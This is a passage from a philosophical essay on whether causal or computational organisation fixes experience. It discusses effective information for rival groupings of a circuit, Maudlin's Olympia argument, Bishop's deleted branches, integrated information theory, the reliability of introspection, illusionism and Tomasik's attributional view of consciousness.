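The two-level gate, which is AND or OR depending on which voltage people call 1, is an easy case for this view. Swapping the labels changes whether the gate computes AND, so "computes AND" fails the first condition. The causal pattern stays the same, because one combination of inputs still leads to one output and the other three still lead to the other. A theory that bases experience on such patterns doesn't need to specify which of the two functions the gate computes. But it rules out the idea that an experience could consist in computing AND, or in adding, rather than in something these share with their relabelled versions. This is a small concession for a functionalist,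 since the causal definition of pain doesn't involve digits.

### Measuring the three-level circuit

Relabelling doesn't help with the circuit whose middle voltage range can be grouped with either the low range or the high one, because the grouping itself is in dispute. Ma and Kanai mention effective information as one criterion for choosing a grain. It measures how much a system's output tells you, on average, about its inputs when you set them to every possible combination equally often. The unit is the bit, which is what you learn from a yes-or-no answer if both answers were equally likely.

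*Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) gives the formula as determinism minus degeneracy. Determinism is high if each input leads reliably to one output. Degeneracy is high if many inputs lead to the same output, so that the output says little about which one occurred. With N possible outputs, and with H standing for uncertainty in bits:

- determinism = log₂N − H(output, once the input is known)
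- degeneracy = log₂N − H(output)

The three-level circuit is perfectly reliable, so knowing its input removes all uncertainty about its output. Its effective information is therefore just the uncertainty of the output, which is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the outputs, where p is each output's probability. Of the nine input combinations, one gives a low output, seven give a middle output and one gives a high output:

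- (1/9) log₂9 + (7/9) log₂(9/7) + (1/9) log₂9 ≈ 0.352 + 0.282 + 0.352 ≈ 0.99 bits

With only two levels there are four combinations, and one of them gives a different output from the other three:

- (1/4) log₂4 + (3/4) log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.500 + 0.311 ≈ 0.81 bits

The table also includes the only other way to form two groups, with the low and high ranges together and the middle range separate.

| Grouping | Determinism | Degeneracy | Effective information |
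|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 1.585 | 0.599 | 0.986 |
| Middle with low (AND) | 1.000 | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Middle with high (OR) | 1.000 | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Low with high | 0.750 | 0.456 | 0.294 |

Three levels score best on the measure, which agrees with Gualtiero Piccinini's "maximal task". The measure does not distinguish AND from OR, because each has one output out of four that differs from the rest.

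The finest division doesn't always score highest on this measure. In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), Erik Hoel describes systems in which a coarser grouping carries more information, because it averages out noise or merges states that do the same thing. Suppose our circuit is faulty, and its output jumps at random between the low and middle ranges unless both inputs are high. The three-level grouping then carries only 0.50 bits, while the AND grouping still carries 0.81 and the OR grouping carries about 0.01. The difference between low and middle outputs carries no information in this circuit, and the measure correctly gives it no weight. So the physics can make one two-way grouping score higher than the other, even though it doesn't in the reliable circuit.

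These figures depend on treating 0 and 1 as equally likely in the AND grouping, although 0 covers two voltage ranges and 1 covers only one. If the nine physical combinations stay equally likely instead, AND and OR each carry 0.50 bits in the reliable circuit, and in the faulty one AND only ties with the three-level grouping. Once the probabilities of the physical inputs are fixed, grouping can never add information. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with raising this as a possible criticism, and replies that coarser descriptions still score higher than finer ones on many other measures of causation.

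Someone could also use how often each input occurs in a creature's surroundings. Suppose each of the plankton's two light receptors is in bright light half the time, dim light a quarter of the time, and darkness a quarter of the time, independently of the other. AND then carries 0.81 bits and OR only 0.34, though three levels still carry the most, at 1.12 bits. This choice would break the tie between AND and OR, but it would also make the answer depend on the light in the water as well as on the animal.

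Ma and Kanai acknowledge that different criteria can select different grains, and that the choice of criterion depends on what one takes consciousness to be. They think experiments can help decide between the theories behind the criteria. That is a reasonable hope, but effective information was not designed to detect experience, and a high score is not by itself a reason to think that a system feels anything.

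### Whether choosing a partition needs an observer

Bishop and Nasuto argue that computation still depends on an observer even when it is tied to mechanisms. If a brain and a computer carry out the same computation, they say, the computation can't be identical to either of them, so it must be a type to which both belong. Describing the mechanism more carefully narrows the type, but somebody still has to decide which physical systems belong to it.

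This reasoning would apply to far too much. Two one-kilogram stones also belong to a type that is identical to neither of them, but they weigh the same whether or not anyone sorts them. Bishop and Nasuto need a reason to think that computational types, unlike weights, have no members until someone picks them out. Their reason is that, in their view, the physical facts don't settle the choices about boundaries and states.

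Ma and Kanai had already answered a similar point from Lerchner, who holds that any choice of states is a choice of alphabet. They reply that a partition, unlike a label, can be wrong about a system, because interventions may fail to produce the effects it predicts. It can also hide stable relations that another partition would reveal.

The fourth row of the table gives an example. Suppose an engineer groups the low and high ranges together as "extreme" and sets both inputs to "extreme". If both are low, the output is low, which is also extreme, but if one is low and the other high, the output is in the middle range. So the grouping gives no rule for the output of two extreme inputs, and renaming cannot supply one. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) requires more generally that grouped states should follow rules of their own.

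But the AND and OR groupings both meet this requirement, since every prediction that either makes about the circuit is true. Requiring partitions to be open to refutation rules out bad ones but can leave more than one good one, and Ma and Kanai accept that data do not uniquely determine a partition. They claim only that the system fixes the grain, given a well-tested partition and a criterion, and not that it determines its own boundary.

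Bishop and Nasuto are therefore right that the physical facts can fit more than one description, though the circuit would follow the rules of both groupings (each up to relabelling) even if nobody had ever described it. Having more than one correct grouping is a problem for theories that need a single answer, because they have to explain why experience goes with one and not another.

### Maudlin's idle machinery

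A different objection is that, even if causal organisation is a fact about a system, it is unclear how all of it could matter to what the system feels now, since it includes what the system would have done in circumstances that never arose. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) built an argument on this point from three claims.

- Running a certain program on certain data is enough for a given experience, such as a toothache.
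- Nothing has that experience unless it is carrying out a computation that isn't trivial.
- What a system experiences during some period depends only on its physical activity in that period.

Maudlin imagines a clockwork computer called Klara, whose memory is a row of water troughs, each representing a binary digit by being full or empty. Klara runs the toothache program, and someone records which trough it visits at each step and what it does there.

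A second machine, Olympia, starts as a single moving arm. The troughs now stand in the order Klara visited them, with pipes joining the copies of any trough that appears twice. The arm travels along the row, filling and emptying troughs just as Klara did. Its movement doesn't depend on what is in them, so it isn't carrying out any interesting computation, and by the second claim it has no toothache.

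Maudlin then adds a float to each trough and a copy of Klara for each step. A block of wood jams each copy's gears in the state Klara had reached at that step. If a trough's contents differed from those on the original run, its float would pull a chain that removed the block, and that copy would take over from the arm. Olympia now responds correctly to any data, so she is running the program. By the first claim, she has a toothache when she runs it on the original data.

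But on the original data, no float moves and no chain pulls, so the copies of Klara stay still. The only activity is the arm's, and it is the same with or without the copies. By the third claim, then, the copies can't affect what Olympia feels. The three claims contradict one another, and Maudlin concludes that running a program is not enough for experience.

He strengthens the argument with two small changes. In one, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, where it touches nothing. The copies would now jam if released, so Olympia is no longer running the program. In the other, the chains slowly rust until they would snap if pulled, and it is hard to believe that a toothache could end at the moment an unused chain becomes too weak.

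Maudlin's argument differs from Hilary Putnam's argument about rocks. As *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* (2018) explains, Maudlin assumes that conditions on what a system would have done exclude arbitrary mappings, but he objects that those conditions bring in parts that do nothing. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness is still possible.

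A follower of Chalmers can also reply that Olympia follows the same program as Klara but doesn't share her fine-grained organisation. Klara's gears constantly affect one another, whereas nothing active in Olympia corresponds to those gears while the arm is moving. Organisational invariance therefore doesn't imply that Olympia has Klara's toothache. Maudlin thinks that silicon or even hydraulic brains might be conscious, provided that their parts affect one another as neurons do.

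The same puzzle arises in an ordinary brain. Maudlin imagines two recordings of a brain, made on different days, in which the same neurons fire in exactly the same pattern. Between the two, someone has cut a connection that played no part in either. The cut changes how the brain would have responded to some events that didn't happen, but surely the experience was the same on both days. Chalmers can agree, because under his principle the same organisation guarantees the same experience, but a change in organisation need not change the experience. It is harder to say what would happen to the experience if someone cut all the unused connections.

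### Bishop's deleted branches

Bishop asks this question about a robot that stares at a red square for a fixed time and whose program, by assumption, gives it a bright experience of red. Wherever the program could branch, it takes the branch for a red square. Bishop deletes the branches the robot never takes, one at a time, until only a fixed sequence of states is left. The robot still reports a red square after each deletion.

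If the first robot sees bright red and the last sees nothing, some deletion must have dulled the experience. But each deletion removes only states the robot was never going to enter. Bishop finds it implausible that such states could affect what the robot sees, and concludes that the first and last robots have the same experience. If he is right, a fixed sequence of states is enough for experience, and he thinks a rock can supply such a sequence.

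This looks like Chalmers's own argument about neurons, except that replacing a neuron with a chip preserves the organisation, whereas deleting branches destroys it. In Bishop's account, Chalmers objects that the final robot is insensitive to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop answers by imagining that the first robot's camera is damaged so that its memory always contains a red square. This robot is also insensitive to its surroundings, but its program is working on the same data as before, so presumably its experience is the same.

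The damaged camera doesn't support Bishop's argument, because it cuts the robot off from the world but leaves every branch of the program in place. If someone wrote the data for a blue square directly into its memory, that robot would report blue, while the one with the deleted branches would not. People who hallucinate are like the robot with the damaged camera, since their brains can still respond to internal changes.

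*Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* is a reply to Bishop. It describes his conclusion as a charge that computationalists cannot be physicalists, because they let two states differ in experience when the states differ only in what would have happened. But deleting a program branch physically changes a computer's memory, and a rusted chain differs physically from a sound one, so a functionalist can still say that experience depends on how the system is built.

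Maudlin would answer that the altered parts still do nothing during the experience. He compares them to pins on a pinball table that the ball never comes near. Removing those pins changes where the ball would have gone after a different shot, but not its path on this one. A functionalist has to insist that experience isn't like the ball's path, and that an unused capacity to respond can be part of what it is to be in pain, which is odd. The alternative is to accept that a machine replaying a fixed sequence could be in pain. That seems worse, because it makes the causal connections between a system's states irrelevant.

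Requiring unused capacities may also bring back the problem of interpretation. The blog post *On Shiller's "Bomb Threats for Functionalists"* discusses a related puzzle about a bomb that threatens to disrupt a system's organisation. One proposed solution is that the system keeps its dispositions and the bomb only stops them from showing. The post expresses doubt that there is always a fact about whether a disposition has been removed or only blocked. For example, someone kept calm by a friend's presence could be described as no longer quick to anger, or as still quick to anger but restrained. Similarly, Olympia has lost the capacity to respond if the metal between her gears counts as part of her, but she still has it if the metal counts as an outside obstacle. Ma and Kanai leave that boundary to the choice of partition, so whether Olympia meets their second condition could depend on where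 someone draws it.

### Integrated information theory

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also bases experience on causal structure, and has its own answer to the question of boundaries. Its starting claim is that an experience exists for its subject and not relative to an observer, and it holds that the physical basis of experience must exist in the same way. As Ma and Kanai describe it, the theory concerns a system's causal powers over itself, meaning the effects its parts have on one another when someone intervenes on them. An experience, according to the theory, is identical to the structure of these powers, provided that the structure is integrated.

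A system is integrated to the extent that its parts do something together that they wouldn't do separately. To measure this, one compares every way of cutting the system in two and finds the cut that makes the least difference. If even that cut changes what the system can do to itself, the system is integrated. The system's boundary and grain are those at which integration is greatest, and overlapping candidates with less integration have no experience of their own. On this theory, a device can't have one experience under one grouping and a second under another, unless the two groupings tie for the greatest integration.

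This is close to what Ma and Kanai want, and they borrow the requirement that observers not supply the structure. But under the theory, the same computation does not guarantee the same experience. For example, two lights might swap states every second, each taking the state the other just had. Cutting the connection in either direction changes what happens, so the pair is slightly integrated. Ten pairs of lights could instead be arranged in a row, with each pair setting the next and no connections running backwards. For ten steps, this row produces the same sequence of states as the original pair. But cutting influence in the backward direction changes nothing, because there are no backward connections. According to the theory, the row therefore has no integration, and so no experience.

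For the same reason, a computer that simulates a brain need not have the brain's experiences. According to the theory, any experience the computer has depends on how its physical parts affect one another, not on the simulated neurons, and the circuits of an ordinary computer are organised very differently from a brain. This contradicts the thesis that the right kind of computational structure is enough for a mind, which Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* calls computational sufficiency.

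Chalmers's replacement argument is a problem for integrated information theory. Suppose an ordinary computer takes over the work of one brain region after another, sending the remaining neurons exactly the signals they would have received. The patient would still praise the bright uniforms and complain about the headache, but the theory implies that the experiences could shrink or disappear as integration fell. Its supporters have to accept that someone like Joe, whose reports no longer match his experience, is possible. A functionalist can avoid this by holding that the computer preserves the organisation that matters, but then has to explain why that organisation is the pattern of simulated neurons rather than the very different pattern of the computer's circuits.

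## What a subject can verify from the inside

It is hard to believe in someone like Joe, who praises bright red uniforms while experiencing only pale pink, because people assume that they can tell what they are feeling. The objection to explaining experience by purpose relies on the same assumption. But a person who calls the toothache "verifiable from the inside" may be making any of three claims:

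- The toothache exists without anyone assigning it.
- The patient knows that it exists.
- The patient knows what constitutes it, meaning what having a toothache consists in.

Ann can know that she has a toothache without knowing whether it depends on how someone else labels the states of her brain. Similarly, a small child can know that she has a coin in her pocket and that it buys sweets, without knowing that it buys them only because other people accept coins. If Ann's toothache depended on a distant scientist's labels, she would still feel it and know that she had it, but she could not learn about the scientist from anything she felt. Animals presumably felt pain long before anyone could label anything, which is a better reason to think that pain doesn't depend on labelling.

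The objection also needs the claim about constitution to rule out purposes that nobody assigned. A patient can know that her tooth hurts without knowing whether the pain consists in a state having the purpose of indicating damage, in a pattern of causes and effects, or in something else.

### Knowing that it hurts

The classic argument that we can know our own experience comes from Descartes, who tried to doubt everything he could. A demon might be deceiving him about the world and even his own body, but he could not be wrong that he was thinking, since doubting is a kind of thinking. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, observes that philosophers who invent such deceptions almost always leave the victim's experiences unchanged. He also mentions Georg Lichtenberg's complaint that Descartes had established only "there is thought", not "I think". On that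 view, a subject in pain could be certain that the pain exists, but not that there is someone who has it.

Chalmers tries to explain where the certainty comes from. His example is Mary, Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist, who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black and white. When she first sees something red, she attends to the experience and thinks "this quality is *such-and-such*". According to Chalmers, the experience fills a slot in the concept she expresses by "such-and-such" and so gives the concept its content, rather than merely causing it. If she had seen green instead, a different quality would have filled the slot, and her belief would have been different but still true. Such a belief, which Chalmers calls a direct phenomenal belief, cannot be false.

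Mary's certainty is informative, because her belief rules out every possibility in which she is seeing some other colour. This distinguishes it from the certainty of "I am here", which is true wherever anyone thinks it.

The guarantee covers very little, however. Someone who thinks "I am in pain" is usually applying a concept they already had, and Chalmers accepts that such beliefs can be mistaken. Someone who expects a burn may briefly take a cold sensation for a hot one. They could be right that the sensation is like *this* but wrong to class it as hot. The guarantee also does not cover experiences nobody is attending to, or beliefs that one is *not* having some experience. People can also be wrong about whether a belief is of the guaranteed kind. Chalmers imagines Nancy, who tries to pick out the exact shade of a coloured patch without noticing that its two halves differ. There is no single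 shade for her concept to contain, but she may think she has succeeded.

People cannot form beliefs like Mary's about their own height. They can only think "my height, whatever it is", or estimate it and perhaps get it wrong. Chalmers infers that people have a special relation to their experiences, which he calls acquaintance, and that this relation also justifies their beliefs about those experiences. Tim Bayne objects that acquaintance gives certainty only to someone who is attentive and not confused, and nobody can be certain that they are. Chalmers replies that this shows at most that people can be unsure whether they are certain, not that they could be wrong about their pain.

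### One thing under two concepts

In "Phenomenal States" (1990), the philosopher Brian Loar argued that a person can have two concepts of the same experience without realising it. Similarly, a cook may know coriander by its smell and have read about *Coriandrum sativum* without realising that they are the same plant. Having pains gives a person the ability to recognise pain, and with it a concept of pain. Neuroscience could supply a second, which describes a physical or functional property. Both concepts might pick out the same property, and no amount of reflection on either would reveal this.

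The comparison with coriander has a weak point. The smell of coriander is distinct from the plant, whereas, as Saul Kripke pointed out, whatever feels like pain is pain. Loar accepted this and held that the concept of pain picks out pain directly, without relying on some further sign of it. But he thought we can pick something out directly without knowing what it consists in.

Livingston's *Phenomenal Concepts and the Problem of Acquaintance* describes David Papineau's model of how this could work. A concept of an experience might have the form "That state: —", with the state itself filling the blank, as a word fills the space between quotation marks. A person could then have a whole brain state in the blank without being able to describe it as a brain state.

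This model resembles Chalmers's slot, so a patient could be acquainted with a toothache without knowing what constitutes it. Some philosophers add that acquaintance reveals an experience's entire nature. If it did, a patient could examine a toothache, find no purpose in it, and conclude that it doesn't consist in having one. But patients find no neurons in their toothaches either, and failing to notice something is different from noticing that it is absent. Fred Dretske and Chalmers have presumably had similar pains, but they came to different views of what pain is.

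### An adder that checks itself

A machine can also check its own output. Suppose an adder has a second part that finds the remainder when each input and the output are divided by 9. Given 27 and 15, the adder shows 42. The second part finds remainders of 0 and 6 for the inputs and 6 for the output. Since 0 + 6 = 6, it turns on a lamp marked "OK". An output of 43 would leave a remainder of 7, so the lamp would stay off. The check misses some errors, such as an output of 24, which also leaves a remainder of 6.

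If we relabel the machine so that every number reads one higher, the inputs become 28 and 16 and the output becomes 43, so the machine now gives the sum minus one. The labels on the second part also go up by one, from 0, 6 and 6 to 1, 7 and 7. These are the correct remainders for 28, 16 and 43, and they fit the new rule because 1 + 7 − 1 = 7. The lamp comes on as before.

Brian Tomasik gives a smaller example on the website Reducing Suffering. A device that takes 0001 and 0001 as inputs and outputs 0010 could be computing 1 + 1 = 2. If people read the digits from right to left, it turns 8 and 8 into 4, and if they swap 0 and 1, it turns 14 and 14 into 13. A second device that repeated the operation and compared the results would find that they match under all three readings.

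So the lamp is good evidence that the machine's parts agree, but no evidence that the machine is adding rather than following a relabelled version of addition. Wittgenstein compared a similar check, using one memory to confirm another, to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports were true.

If a patient knew about a toothache by having one part of the brain confirm what another part registers, that would show only that the two parts agree. But on an acquaintance account, the toothache is part of the patient's belief about it, so a relabelling could not separate the two.

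But containing a thing is not enough to know about it. A paint shop could print a card that reads "this colour is:" followed by a painted square. The card would never be wrong, but it would know nothing about the colour. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, similarly argues that putting iron filings into a representation would not make it represent iron. Following Georges Rey, he adds that some mechanism would have to read the quality and pass it to the rest of the mind. That mechanism could misread the quality, and the patient would then be no better placed than the adder.

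Chalmers can answer that acquaintance is a basic relation, not a mechanism. Frankish objects that the brain has to represent a pain for the patient to think or talk about it, and representations can be wrong, so acquaintance could never make anything the patient thinks or says certain. This seems a fair criticism of acquaintance as an explanation. Chalmers himself introduces it as whatever relation makes beliefs like Mary's possible. That identifies what a subject would need beyond the adder's lamp, but it doesn't explain how anyone has it.

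### Duplicates that give the same answer

Chalmers had already raised a deeper difficulty in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), which he called "the paradox of phenomenal judgement". In philosophy, a zombie is an exact physical duplicate of a person that has no experiences. Its brain sends the same signals to its mouth, so it says "my tooth hurts" with the same conviction. If zombies are even possible, it seems that someone could explain everything people say about their experiences without mentioning any experience. A silicon duplicate with the same causal organisation but no experiences would raise the same problem.

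Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, turned this into a research programme. The "hard problem" is to explain why physical processes in the brain come with experience at all. The meta-problem is to explain why people think there is a hard problem. Since thinking and saying so are things that brains do, Chalmers expects an ordinary scientific explanation. He then considers an argument that such an explanation would undermine what people believe about experience:

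1. There is a correct explanation of people's beliefs about experience that is independent of experience.
2. If there is such an explanation, people have no justification for those beliefs.
3. So people have no justification for their beliefs about experience.

People use the same form of argument against belief in gods. Chalmers thinks it fails here, partly because a belief can depend on something that an explanation of the belief doesn't mention. A scientist could explain someone's belief that there is a table in the room by describing atoms and light, without using the word "table". The belief would still be justified, because those atoms make up the table and the table causes the belief. He also argues that a zombie doesn't share the patient's belief, whatever it says, because its concept of pain is empty without experience.

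This may protect the patient's knowledge, but it makes looking inward useless as a test, because the zombie would also look inward and answer yes. Chalmers admits to some discomfort about this. If the brain's structure explains why people insist they have experiences, and that structure could have existed without any experience, it seems lucky that they are right. He quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that, on such a view, the physical Chalmers writes papers that "just happen to be perfectly right".

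Functionalists can easily explain why people aren't just lucky to be right when they say they are in pain. If being in pain consists in having the organisation that makes people say they are in pain, then nothing with that organisation could say so sincerely and be wrong in the way a zombie would be. So functionalism explains rather well the inside verification that some people cite against it. Integrated information theory and theories based on evolutionary history have more trouble, since both allow a duplicate to give all the same reports without the experience.

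Dretske's theory also has the odd consequence that a patient who knows her tooth hurts could infer that she has ancestors without looking for any evidence of them, because the theory holds that only a state with an evolved purpose can hurt. Swampman could reason the same way and would wrongly conclude that he has ancestors. A defender can reply that the patient isn't relying on introspection alone, because she also needs Dretske's theory, just as a chemist needs chemistry to infer from a glass of water that there is hydrogen in the room. That answers the objection that she learns about her history just by introspecting. But the theory still implies that Swampman is wrong when he believes his own tooth hurts, which is harder to accept than his being wrong about his ancestors.

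Nobody else can settle the matter by asking the subject. One argument imagines replacing a patient's neurons with silicon chips. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness* takes up the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's point that people who doubt silicon can support experience have no reason to trust the patient's reports that all is well once half the neurons are chips. White, in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, doubts that the meta-problem of explaining why people report a hard problem will help either. Each of the main positions can explain those reports, and White sees no way to choose between the explanations without already assuming one of the positions.

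Papineau is more hopeful. In *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* (2019), he agrees that explaining these intuitions is the key to a satisfactory account of consciousness, but he finds it implausible that they come from the gap between physical and phenomenal concepts. The coriander example supports him. A cook who learns that the two names belong to one plant accepts it at once, while people who hear that pain is brain activity often still feel that it can't be. Loar's point shows that pain and brain activity could be the same, but not why this is so hard to believe.

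### Errors of introspection

Schwitzgebel has also collected evidence that people are poor judges of their own experience. In "The Unreliability of Naive Introspection" (2008), he notes that many people say they see a wide area in sharp detail. Anyone can test this by staring straight ahead and slowly moving a playing card in from the side. Most people can't name the card until it is close to the centre of their visual field. He also describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about having to do the dishes. He looks inward sincerely and finds no anger, but concedes that she is usually right.

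These errors concern what an experience is like or which emotion a person is feeling. They weaken the claim that subjects know their experiences, but mostly where the claim concerns details. Someone who overestimates the sharpness of the visual field is still seeing something. Rapaport insists that there is a "beetle" in his own box but accepts that he may be misled about it or misremember it.

The errors support the claim that experiences exist without anyone assigning them. If a person can be wrong about how sharp the edge of the visual field looks, then the person's judgment doesn't determine how it looks. But the errors also give us reason to doubt that introspection can reveal what constitutes an experience. A person who cannot tell whether the edge of the visual field is sharp is unlikely to know by introspection whether a toothache consists in having a purpose.

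People believe they have detailed experiences of their visual field that they don't have. Illusionists go further and think people might be making this mistake about all their experiences.

### Illusionism

Frankish compares experience to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought. Scientists faced with an apparent case could revise physics to allow for it, explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. He recommends the third approach for experience. On his view, which he calls strong illusionism, no state has a felt quality. The brain has sensory states with complicated physical properties, and introspection misrepresents these properties as simple felt qualities. A weak illusionist says only that experience lacks some features it seems to have, such as being private or impossible to describe.

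Frankish's case rests partly on people having no independent way to check introspection. Someone who suspects an optical illusion can change position or use a ruler, but someone with a toothache can't examine the pain from another viewpoint. When scientists examine the brain from outside, they don't find the quality that people report from introspection. Frankish argues that if a property is detectable from only one viewpoint and resists explanation, the simplest hypothesis is that it doesn't exist. He grants in *Not Disillusioned* (2016) that people have a powerful intuition that it does, but thinks it is rational not to trust that intuition for now.

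Many realists reply that an illusion of experience is already an experience. If it seems to me that my tooth hurts, then it hurts. John Searle writes that "where consciousness is concerned the existence of the appearance is the reality". Frankish answers that "seems" is ambiguous. If it means having an experience with a certain feel, then nothing can seem painful without a feel. Illusionists use it to mean that the brain represents itself as being in a state with that feel, and this representation could be false.

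Chalmers, who is a realist, agrees that this makes illusionism coherent. The apparent sharpness of the whole visual field can be a false judgement rather than a further, sharp experience. He still rejects illusionism because people sometimes feel pain, and if strong illusionism is true, nobody does. An illusionist will say that the theory predicts he would find it obvious that people feel pain. Chalmers replies that his evidence is the pain, not the fact that he finds it obvious.

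Neither side seems to have anything to add. The slogan about appearance and reality doesn't refute Frankish, because it relies on the assumption that appearances are experiences. The realist's case depends on the pain itself, which is very persuasive to anyone in pain, but a zombie could make the case in the same words.

Illusionism still raises questions about purpose, because an illusion is a kind of error, and something counts as an error only relative to a standard. Illusionists have to explain why an introspective state falsely represents a felt quality rather than accurately representing some physical property of the brain. Frankish suggests that the state's role in mental processing, including its links to other concepts, could fix what it represents. But if Saul Kripke's argument about machines is right, causal roles alone don't settle what counts as a mistake.

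An evolved purpose could supply a standard for judging introspection, but an introspective error need not be a failure to meet it. Frankish favourably describes Nicholas Humphrey's theory that natural selection favoured the illusion of phenomenal consciousness because it gave creatures a new interest in their own existence. If Humphrey is right, introspection serves its purpose by misrepresenting the brain.

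### Experience as something people attribute

Tomasik rejects the objection's starting point in another way. On the website Reducing Suffering, he compares being conscious to being a table. Someone could imagine a table shape inside any large block of wood, but people call only some objects tables, because the description fits those objects more naturally. In his view, people likewise attribute consciousness to some physical systems, and no further fact makes the attribution correct or incorrect.

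He accepts that computations depend on interpretation, and proposes to count every interpretation of a system, weighted by how plausible it is. If V is the moral value of the computation that a system carries out under an interpretation, and w is that interpretation's weight, then:

- value of the system = sum of V × w over all interpretations, where the weights add up to 1

Interpretations get more weight if they are simple and if the system would have responded correctly to other inputs. On one version, each extra bit needed to state an interpretation halves its weight. Suppose a device built from three-level circuits runs a program for pain, with a value of −100, under one grouping of the levels, and a program with a value of 0 under another. If the groupings are equally simple, the device's value is −50. If the grouping for pain takes one bit less to state, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3,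 and the value is about −67.

Unlike a functionalist who accepts both groupings, Tomasik doesn't have to say that the device is in pain regardless of what anyone prefers. For him, the figure of −67 helps people decide how much to care, and someone who chose different weights would not be overlooking a fact. He also faces no regress of conscious interpreters, since the attributing brain is just another physical system.

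This view becomes difficult when the patient applies it to herself. If she adopted weights that gave her own brain a value of zero, her tooth would hurt as much as before. Tomasik can reply that the processes that make her hold her jaw continue whatever anyone calls them, just as a table still holds up plates if people stop calling it a table. A realist will agree about the processes but insist that whether she hurts doesn't depend on what anyone calls them.

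### How much of the objection survives

| Position | Does the toothache exist unassigned? | Does the patient know that it exists? | Does the patient know what constitutes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintance (Chalmers) | Yes | Yes, if she attends to it | She knows its quality, but not from this alone how it relates to the brain |
| Two concepts (Loar) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strong illusionism (Frankish) | No, though the brain states behind the illusion do | No, she is mistaken | No |
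| Attribution (Tomasik) | The physical process does, but its counting as pain does not | Only as she knows that something is a table | There is nothing to know beyond the physical process |

On Loar's view, the objection succeeds against assigned purposes. It leaves open whether the toothache consists in having an evolved or self-maintaining purpose, because the patient could know such a state by its feel without recognising that it involves a purpose. Chalmers's account of acquaintance leads to the same conclusion. His other arguments that experience is not physical depend on what people can coherently conceive, not on what a patient verifies about a toothache.

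If Frankish is right, the toothache is no longer a counterexample, because the patient's certainty is part of what needs explaining. If Tomasik is right, the objection loses the contrast it depends on, because whether a device adds and whether a creature is in pain are both questions about how best to describe a physical system. The system's purpose could then be one good reason for choosing a description.
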